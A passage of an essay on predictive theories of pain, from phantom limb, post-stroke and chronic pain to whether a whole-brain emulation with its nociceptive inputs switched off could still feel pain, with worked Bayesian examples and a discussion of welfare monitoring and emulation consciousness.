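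Moseley's main objection to the interpretation was that the ganglia may send signals that the brain then processes wrongly. Closing the eyes can relieve a migraine patient who is sensitive to light, but that doesn't mean the eyes are at fault. Haim-Moshe Adahan, one of Vaso's co-authors, partly agrees. In IASP's *Silencing phantom limb pain by silencing the DRG*, he writes that the brain generates phantom pain, as it does all pain, but only because of faulty signals from the ganglia.

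The brain must have some part in phantom pain, because similar nerve signals don't hurt every amputee. The psychologist Martin Diers, in IASP's *Phantom limb pain*, cites evidence of continuing nerve input in amputees who have no phantom pain. Researchers at Aarhus University also found that neuromas, the tangles of nerve that form in a stump, are common in amputees with and without pain. Signals from the damaged nerves therefore seem to be necessary for most phantom pain but not sufficient. Differences in expectation might partly explain why some amputees have pain and others don't.

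Some cases still look like exceptions. Schmitgen, Saal and colleagues (2021), in *Musical Hallucinations in Chronic Pain*, describe a woman whose phantom pain persisted after lidocaine injections into her stump and the two main nerves of her leg. The case report *Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block* describes a patient whose phantom pain appeared after a nerve block. But the ganglia can still fire after these injections. Vaso and colleagues mention a few people whose old phantom pain came back after a spinal anaesthetic, which should have stopped signals from the ganglia as well. They suggest that the injection briefly irritated the nerve cells. Without a recording from those cells, both this explanation and the idea that the pain came from the brain alone are guesses.

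A simulation shows another way that pain could occur without nociceptors firing. *The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited* models a spinal gate that adjusts itself to its usual input. After a simulated amputation removes all input, the gate sometimes settles into a state where it still sends a pain signal to the brain. The circuit doesn't estimate threat, so proof that pain can occur without nociceptors firing wouldn't show that the brain had inferred the pain.

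### Pain after a stroke

Pain after a stroke, UCSF's example of pain without nociception, is a better candidate for pain that starts in the brain, because the damage is there. But researchers concluded that it depends on signals from the body that the damaged brain misinterprets. When they injected lidocaine around the nerves of the painful area in eight patients, the spontaneous pain stopped completely in seven and halved in the other, PAINWeek reports.

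The study had no placebo group, and some of the lidocaine could have reached the brain through the blood. Decentrialz lists a double-blind trial, *The Role of Peripheral Afferents in Modulating Post-stroke Central Pain*, that compares nerve blocks with saline and should help settle the question.

If the result holds, it supports an inferential account in one respect. A nerve block stops touch and temperature signals as well as nociceptive ones, and these patients had no obvious injury where it hurt, so their brains may have been turning harmless signals into pain. Such pain would not need a nociceptive signal, but it would still depend on signals from the body.

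### Chronic pain as an inference from harmless sensations

Hechler and colleagues propose that something similar happens in many people with chronic pain whose brains are undamaged. Their example is Sarah, a 13-year-old who has had abdominal pain since a severe inflammation more than a year ago. She runs for a bus on the day of an exam and feels a mild stitch. Another girl would attribute the stitch to running, but Sarah's brain expects pain, so it interprets the stitch as a sign of pain, and she feels pain.

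To illustrate how much the prior matters, suppose that a stitch occurs 60 per cent of the time when something is wrong in the abdomen and 20 per cent of the time when nothing is. Suppose also that Sarah's prior probability that something is wrong is 30 per cent, and the other girl's is 2 per cent.

Sarah: (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.56

The other girl: (0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.06

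After the same stitch, Sarah's brain estimates a 56 per cent chance that something is wrong, and the other girl's estimates 6 per cent. If the 56 per cent becomes Sarah's next prior, a second stitch raises it to 79 per cent. The estimate rises only if her brain treats stitches as more likely when something is wrong. If it learned that they are equally likely either way, a stitch wouldn't change the estimate. Treatment could therefore try to change what Sarah thinks a stitch means, as well as how much pain she expects.

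Hechler and colleagues treat the probability of pain as the perception of it. However, a 56 per cent chance that something is wrong could go with severe pain, slight pain or just worry, so the model needs another step to determine how much it hurts.

Hechler and colleagues also suggest that when Sarah doesn't feel the strong stomach sensations she expects, she may rub or tense her stomach until she does. They call this active inference. In the earlier example of the cyclist, active inference moved the body towards the state she needed, an undamaged elbow, but here it would move Sarah towards the state she most wants to avoid. They suggest that she may prefer to overpredict pain so that fewer episodes go untreated. That could explain why she takes painkillers early, but not why she would produce the sensations herself. And if tensing her stomach does make it hurt, there may be a nociceptive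 signal.

They admit that there is little evidence for this part of the theory. The evidence for stronger expectations is somewhat better. People with fibromyalgia, a condition with widespread pain, had larger brain responses while waiting for laser heat than people with osteoarthritis or no pain. That shows a difference in anticipation, but because the heat was a real noxious stimulus, it doesn't show that expectations make harmless sensations hurt.

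Alternatively, Sarah's inflammation may have left her nerves oversensitive, so that a stitch now produces a nociceptive signal. The IASP has a category for something like this, nociplastic pain, which arises from altered nociception without clear evidence of tissue damage or of disease in the sensory nerves. A patient who reports pain from a light touch could have a sensitive spinal cord, a brain that expects pain, or both, so Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that all patients with nociplastic pain must have heightened nociception. But Hechler and colleagues haven't ruled out sensitive nerves either, and sensitive nerves would produce nearly the same symptoms as a brain that expects pain.

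Schmitgen and colleagues suggest that chronic pain may be a percept that the brain generates internally, like a hallucination. After electrical stimulation of the cingulate cortex, two of their patients heard music that wasn't playing. One was a violinist who had heard such music for most of her life, until severe pain drowned it out. Ingraham objects that hallucinations come from drugs or disorders of the brain, not from a person's psychology. This objection matters more to whether worry can create pain than to the question here, because a pain caused by a brain disorder could still occur without a nociceptive signal. The main weakness of the evidence is that the patients hallucinated music rather than pain, and both had nerve or brain damage that could explain their pain in other ways.

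### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that pain can occur without injury or a noxious stimulus. There is also good evidence that it can occur without nociceptors firing, because touch can hurt when the spinal cord is oversensitive. There is only weak evidence that expectation alone can cause pain, with no activity in the pathway to the brain. The sham-current experiments come closest to showing this, but the pain in them was mostly mild and in a part of the body where small aches are common.

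Pain may be possible without a nociceptive signal. *Experiencing pain* (2025) describes pain as a complex pattern of brain activity normally caused by stimuli or damaged nerves. If so, anything else that produced the pattern should hurt too. Surgeons have occasionally caused pain in awake patients by stimulating the posterior insula, which suggests that the right brain activity is enough. But nobody has shown that expectation alone can produce the same activity.

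People born without working nociceptors don't feel pain from injuries. A reader on the IASP website asked Moseley whether this disproves the claim that pain can occur without nociception. It may not, because the brain may first have to learn from nociceptors what to expect, and these people's brains may never have had the chance. An adult who loses all nociceptive signals after decades of feeling pain would be a better test of whether expectation can cause pain by itself.

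A temporary nerve block could safely create that situation. Volunteers would first learn, from shocks to one hand, that higher numbers on a dial mean more pain. On another day, a doctor would inject either an anaesthetic or salt water around the nerves of that arm, then check that the anaesthetised hand could feel neither touch nor heat. The experimenters would then show numbers on the dial in random order but deliver no current. Because a numb hand gives people good reason to expect no pain, the experimenters would have to persuade the volunteers that this kind of current can hurt even through an anaesthetic, and ask them how much pain they expected.

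The table uses the formula to show what might happen to people who still expect 80. When the nerves are working, that expectation has a weight of one fifth.

| Account | Salt water | Complete nerve block |
|---|---|---|
| Pain needs a signal from the body | Little or none | None |
| Bayesian, if the brain treats a silent nerve as evidence of safety | 16 | 16 |
| Bayesian, if the brain treats a blocked nerve as missing evidence | 16 | Up to 80 |

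The two Bayesian rows differ greatly because a missing signal has no precision, so the expectation gets all the weight. Theorists would have to say beforehand which version they meant, because otherwise almost any pain in the numb hand would count as a success.

Reports could still be biased, so another group should see the same numbers while knowing that the machine was off. The experimenters could also offer money for accepting another round, since people who feel pain should want more money than people who only say they do. A brain scan could test whether the response resembled the response to real shocks that were rated equally painful.

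Even with the nerve block, the brain could excite neurons in the dorsal horn through its descending pathways, and those neurons could send a signal back up without any input from the arm. To rule this out, researchers would need to record from the spinal cord during the experiment, or repeat it on the legs of people with a completely severed cord. In those people, no spinal signal from below the cut could reach the brain, although neurons just above it might still fire.

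## What follows for a brain emulation with its pain inputs switched off

A nerve block in a living person leaves some doubt about whether every signal has stopped. The people running a whole-brain emulation could remove that doubt by switching off each nociceptive input in the software and checking that nothing got through. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, so if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. In an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he also said that virtual painkillers might be "way better than real painkillers", because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Opioids, by comparison, act on many parts of the nervous system at once and often leave some of the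 pain.

No one can yet emulate a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) reports that no one has recorded the whole brain of any organism at single-neuron resolution. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) think detailed human emulations may be decades away, though AI could speed up the research.

### Why the painkiller might fail

If predictive accounts of pain are right, switching off the inputs might not be enough:

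1. Pain is the output of a generative model that combines what the brain expects with signals from the body.
2. A faithful emulation copies that model, including its priors.
3. The model can produce pain when no nociceptive signal arrives.
4. An emulation can have experiences, so it would feel the pain that its model produces.
5. Therefore, switching off an emulation's nociceptive inputs may not prevent pain.

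The argument combines claims from several separate literatures, and none of the authors who make those claims combines them. Büchel and colleagues and the other Bayesian theorists assert the first premise, but Casser and Klein reject it.

The second premise follows from how emulation is defined. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's definition, on which the software has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. The definition doesn't mention priors, but if a brain has them, they are part of that structure. But *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines an emulation as a model that aims to match the brain at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so a copy might reproduce every connection between neurons and still get the opioid levels wrong. If opioids carry information about precision, as Büchel and colleagues suspect, that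 emulation would have the right expectations but give them the wrong weight.

Tabor and colleagues nearly assert the third premise when they explain phantom limb pain as an estimate of threat that the brain can no longer test. The evidence for this premise is weak, since nobody has shown that expectation alone can cause pain when the whole pathway is inactive. But the conclusion is only that switching off the inputs *may* fail to prevent pain. That possibility would still matter to a laboratory that treated the missing inputs as proof that its emulations felt no pain.

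### No signal and a signal of safety

Suppose researchers scan the brain of the man with the burnt hand just before a dressing change, when he expects a pain of 80 with an SD of 20. They then run the emulation without any nociceptive input. The precision of his expectation is 1 ÷ 20², or 0.0025. If the emulated brain gets no information from the missing input, the input has a precision of zero, and its value makes no difference:

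estimate = (0.0025 × 80 + 0 × input) ÷ (0.0025 + 0) = 80

But the emulated brain might instead treat the silence as a reading of zero from a hand that usually sends reliable signals, with an SD of 10. The input's precision is then 0.01:

estimate = (0.0025 × 80 + 0.01 × 0) ÷ (0.0025 + 0.01) = 16

A smoke alarm's silence is ambiguous in the same way. It is good evidence that there is no fire if the battery works and no evidence if the battery is dead, and a listener can't tell which from the silence alone.

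The researchers can't choose between these results just by deciding whether to hold the input at zero or delete it, because a neuron that receives no impulses from a fibre is in much the same position as one whose fibre is missing. The result depends on how much reliability the rest of the model assigns to the silence, and many levels are possible between the two extremes.

| How the emulated brain treats the silence | Estimated pain |
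|---|---|
| As a reliable reading of zero (SD 10) | 16 |
| As a less reliable reading (SD 20) | 40 |
| As a very unreliable reading (SD 40) | 64 |
| As no information | 80 |

Other sensations might help determine whether the brain takes the absence of nociceptive signals as evidence that the body is safe. If the simulated hand still sends signals about touch, warmth and position, the brain has some evidence that the connection works and that the hand is fine. If the whole hand goes numb, as a mouth does at the dentist, the brain can more easily dismiss the missing signals. On the Bayesian account, switching off only the nociceptive inputs might be kinder than removing all sensation. This is a guess, and causal inference complicates it. The gap between an expected 80 and a reading of zero is so large that the brain might reject one of them completely. It would then feel no pain if it rejected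 the expectation, or the full 80 if it rejected the reading.

Under predictive coding, it also matters where the researchers make the cut. In the simplest version of the theory, the fibres from the spinal cord to the brain carry prediction errors. If the researchers emulate the cord and set the signal from the hand to zero, the error is −80. With a gain of 0.8, this brings the estimate down to 16. But if they emulate only the brain and set the incoming errors to zero, nothing corrects the prediction:

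estimate = 80 + 0.8 × 0 = 80

If silence stands for zero error, the emulated brain would then respond as if it had predicted the signal perfectly. But if neurons signal errors by firing faster or slower than a steady background rate, total silence might mean that the signal was far weaker than predicted, and the pain should fall. So the same line of code could have opposite effects, depending on how neurons signal errors, which neuroscientists have not worked out.

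### What the emulation would learn

If the emulated brain treats the silence as reliable evidence of safety and each posterior becomes the next prior, the pain falls to 16 after the first reading, 9 after the second, 6 after the third and about 2 after the tenth. If the silence carries no information, the estimate stays at 80. The man's certainty might fade over time, but this alone would not reduce the pain, because his expectation would still be centred on 80. It would make a later signal of safety more effective. If the SD of his expectation had grown to 40, one reliable signal would bring the pain down to about 5 instead of 16.

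An emulation could also lose this learning. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg points out that people could stop emulations, delete them and restore them from backups. Every copy restored from the original scan would again expect 80, whatever earlier copies had learned, so a laboratory that restarted the same scan each morning would repeat the worst part of the experience each time.

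A disconnected emulation would not always be in pain. If the researchers had scanned the man on an ordinary day, when he expected no pain, his prior and the resulting estimate would both have a mean of zero, whether or not his brain treated the lack of input as reliable. The argument applies to brains that expect pain at the time of the scan, and to emulations that come to expect it later, perhaps because they learn what an experiment involves. The first group could be fairly large. Scanning would probably destroy the original brain, so the earliest donors might be people who were already dying, and some of them would be in pain.

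An emulation based on many people would be harder to predict. Bradley and Saad imagine one called Emma, whose makers set many of her parameters to the average across thousands of scanned brains. At first her processing is incoherent, and later it resembles dreaming or psychosis. Averaging the brains' connections would not necessarily average their expectations, so her makers could not assume that Emma's prior was neutral, even if every donor had been free of pain.

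### What the other accounts imply

The embodied theory holds that hormones and the immune system do some of the predicting, so the effect of switching off pain inputs depends on whether the emulation has a body. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* states that any emulated brain will need an emulated body in a simulated environment. If that body includes inflammation and stress hormones, switching off the nociceptors leaves other signs of threat in place, which the researchers would also have to deal with.

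An emulation with no body is a harder case for the theory. It would lack systems that Kiverstein and colleagues count as part of pain, so perhaps it could not have pain as we know it. But they suggest that the strength of pain depends on how uncertain an organism is about its safety. A brain that expected signals from a heartbeat, breathing and the pressure of a chair, but received none, might be extremely uncertain. Supporters of the theory would therefore need to say whether it predicts no pain or great distress, since it could predict either.

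On the transduction view, switching off the inputs should mostly work, because fear multiplies the incoming signal, and a signal of zero stays zero however frightened the man is. The result depends mainly on where the cut is made. Klein's transducer includes the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, which could remain active without its nociceptive input. Touch fibres might excite it, or it might keep sending a pain signal without any input, as the simulated gate in *The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited* sometimes did. Cutting between the cord and the brain would block the signal in both cases.

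Cutting inputs below the brain would not stop pain that began in the brain. Surgeons have caused pain by stimulating the posterior insula, so an emulation might feel pain if a fault made its insula fire in the same way. This problem would arise under every account, and Sandberg warns that early scans might be flawed enough to produce brain-damaged emulations. Casser's version of transduction also allows mistaken perceptions to trigger pain, so the man's hand might hurt if his emulated sense of position wrongly indicated that it was tightly clenched.

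| Account | Would switching off the nociceptors prevent pain? | What might still cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Only if the brain expects no pain or fully accepts the silence | A strong expectation of pain |
| Embodied, with a simulated body | Not reliably | Simulated inflammation and hormones |
| Embodied, with no body | Unclear | The loss of every signal the brain expects from a body |
| Transduction (Klein) | Mostly | Activity in an emulated dorsal horn |
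| Transduction (Casser) | Mostly | A mistaken sense of touch or position |

Phantom limb pain is probably the closest human parallel, since an emulated brain without a body has in effect lost all its limbs. Most people who lose a limb have phantom pain, but Vaso and colleagues' lidocaine injections suggest that the pain depends on nerve cells beside the spinal cord, which an emulation of the brain alone would not include. If so, an amputee's emulation might be free of phantom pain from the start, unless the programmers supplied those cells' signals by mistake. The injections are some of the best evidence that switching off the inputs would stop pain, but they are not decisive, because the patients still had the rest of their bodies and their brains may have taken the lack of signals as evidence of safety.

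### Changing the expectation

If an expectation can cause pain by itself, as in the Bayesian argument, an emulation could still feel pain with its pain inputs switched off. Leaving out the whole pain system would avoid this problem. Sandberg told Live Science that caring for emulated animals might mean doing this or giving them virtual painkillers. But it is hard to know what to leave out, because no region of the brain deals only with pain. Removing the insula or the cingulate cortex would remove many other functions and make the emulation less faithful, which would defeat the purpose for researchers who wanted to study pain or fear.

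A more precise remedy would change the numbers in the model. The table shows what several changes would do for the man who expects 80.

| Change to the emulation | Pain if the silence carries no information | Pain if the brain trusts the silence (SD 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 16 |
| Make the expectation less certain (SD 40) | 80 | 5 |
| Lower the expected pain to 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Lower the expected pain to 0 | 0 | 0 |

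Only lowering the expected pain helps in both columns. Reducing the man's certainty does nothing if his brain has no other information to use. The researchers could also send a false signal of safety, such as the normal activity of a healthy hand, and make it as convincing as possible. On the Bayesian account, that would relieve his pain more than sending no signal.

Nobody knows where a brain stores its expectation of pain. It is probably spread across many connections that also store other things, including memories the man would want to keep. Telling him that his body is gone and nothing can hurt it might not help, because people with phantom pain know that the limb is missing and still feel the pain. Repeated experience of safety might work better. A computer could run that experience very quickly, though the man would still have to live through it.

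Editing an emulation's expectations may also be a form of brainwashing, even if the aim is kind. Anyone who can set its expected pain to 0 can also set it to 100. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could change or erase an emulation's mental states. A human emulation might give informed consent to the change, but an emulated mouse could not.

Another option is to leave the pain and remove the suffering. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) suggests changing a system's model of itself so that outcomes it would rather avoid no longer cause inescapable distress, but leaves open whether this would make the system perform worse. Pain asymbolia, which Gerrans explains by a change in how the brain models the self, gives a rough idea of the result. Patients with asymbolia often fail to protect themselves, which suggests that performance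 could get worse. Failing to do so would matter less in a simulated world where programmers could make injuries harmless.

### Watching for signs of suffering

A proposal called Access Monitor Prevent combines several of these ideas. Under it, people could create an advanced digital mind only if they had good grounds for knowing what its experiences were like. They would then monitor the mind and keep it out of any state that is associated with suffering in humans. Proponents think this approach suits whole-brain emulation better than other kinds of AI, because an emulation works like a brain whose experiences we already know something about.

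The "access" part depends on a thought experiment. Suppose a woman has toothache, and surgeons replace her neurons with chips that do exactly the same job, at most a tenth of her brain at a time. Because the chips do what the neurons did, she goes on saying that her tooth hurts. If the finished system felt something very different, at least one of the replacements must have changed her experience a good deal. The surgeons could switch back and forth between that replacement and the original neurons, and her toothache would come and go while she insisted that it was constant. The proponents find this implausible in a normally working mind. They conclude that if the finished system is conscious, its experiences are similar to hers. An emulation passes the test if surgeons could in principle turn a normal human brain into it through steps like these.

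The argument is most convincing for a sudden change, such as red turning into green. Pain comes in degrees, so a toothache of 80 points could fall to zero in ten steps of 8. It is less obvious that the woman would have to notice one of these steps. The proponents admit that their test shows only that the two sets of experiences are not very different.

Access Monitor Prevent allows people to shield an emulation from harmful stimuli, and switching off its nociceptive inputs seems to be one way of doing that. It does not allow them to remove a "pain centre", because the emulation would no longer work like a normal human brain, and they would lose their grounds for knowing what it felt. The proponents consider relaxing this rule, for instance to allow an artificial form of asymbolia. Lowering the emulation's expectation of pain might not require relaxing the rule, since a normal person could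 have the lower expectation.

Pain that comes from expectation is especially hard to monitor because researchers have mostly developed their brain measures of pain with real noxious stimuli. In the placebo experiment with twins, pain ratings fell but one such measure, the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), hardly changed. If those ratings reflected real changes in pain, a monitor based on the NPS could miss the pain that remained after someone switched off the inputs. Researchers could inspect every neuron in an emulation, which no scanner can do in a living person, but they would still need the right theory to know which activity represented the estimate of pain. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) adds that suffering in AI may not look the way we expect, which makes it hard to plan for.

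Because the emulation is software, researchers could pause it after every simulated millisecond, look for signs of pain and intervene before any pain had lasted long enough to matter. However, they might not know what an unfamiliar state would lead to until they let it run.

Somebody also needs a reason to do the monitoring. Chomanski doubts that a single regulator would always put emulations' welfare above its own interests. He suggests that human emulations could earn money, pay competing agencies to protect them, and leave an agency that did a bad job. Animal emulations couldn't do this, so he proposes letting people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He acknowledges that this might give some people a financial interest in finding abuse, or even in abuse occurring.

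### Whether an emulation can feel anything

The fourth premise, that an emulation can have experiences, is as disputed as the others. The usual argument for it starts from physics. Chomanski quotes Tyler Bancroft, who argues that brain cells obey physical laws, that mathematics can describe them to any level of precision, and that computers can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes that if the brain produces consciousness, we have to consider that a simulation might be conscious too. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a simulation of a person's brain couldn't behave just like the original.

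An emulation could behave like the original without feeling what the original felt. To argue that it would also have those feelings, most defenders rely on functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Chomanski describes an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who suggests that consciousness might depend on neurons' particular hardware, such as the way they convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, to have a chance of being conscious, an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than its supporters suppose. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* warns that people tend to assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in humans. This is a better objection to conscious chatbots than to conscious emulations, since the case for emulations rests on copying the brain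 and not on the emulation's intelligence.

The predictive accounts do not settle whether the emulation has experiences. A spreadsheet can apply the formula to the man's numbers and get 16, but nobody thinks the spreadsheet feels pain. Access Monitor Prevent doesn't settle the question either, because its comparison of an emulation's experiences with a human's assumes that the emulation has some.

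Sandberg told Live Science that we may have to build a human emulation and ask whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answer would not prove that it was conscious, because a faithful copy of the man would say that his hand hurt whenever he would have said so, whether or not it felt anything. But the answer would help to test the third premise. If the emulation expected 80, received no nociceptive signal and still sincerely reported pain, then whatever produces such reports in the man would still work with the pain inputs switched off. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's rule for such cases, which is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. Under that rule, the researchers would have to look for another way to treat the reported pain, as a doctor would if a patient still hurt after a nerve block.
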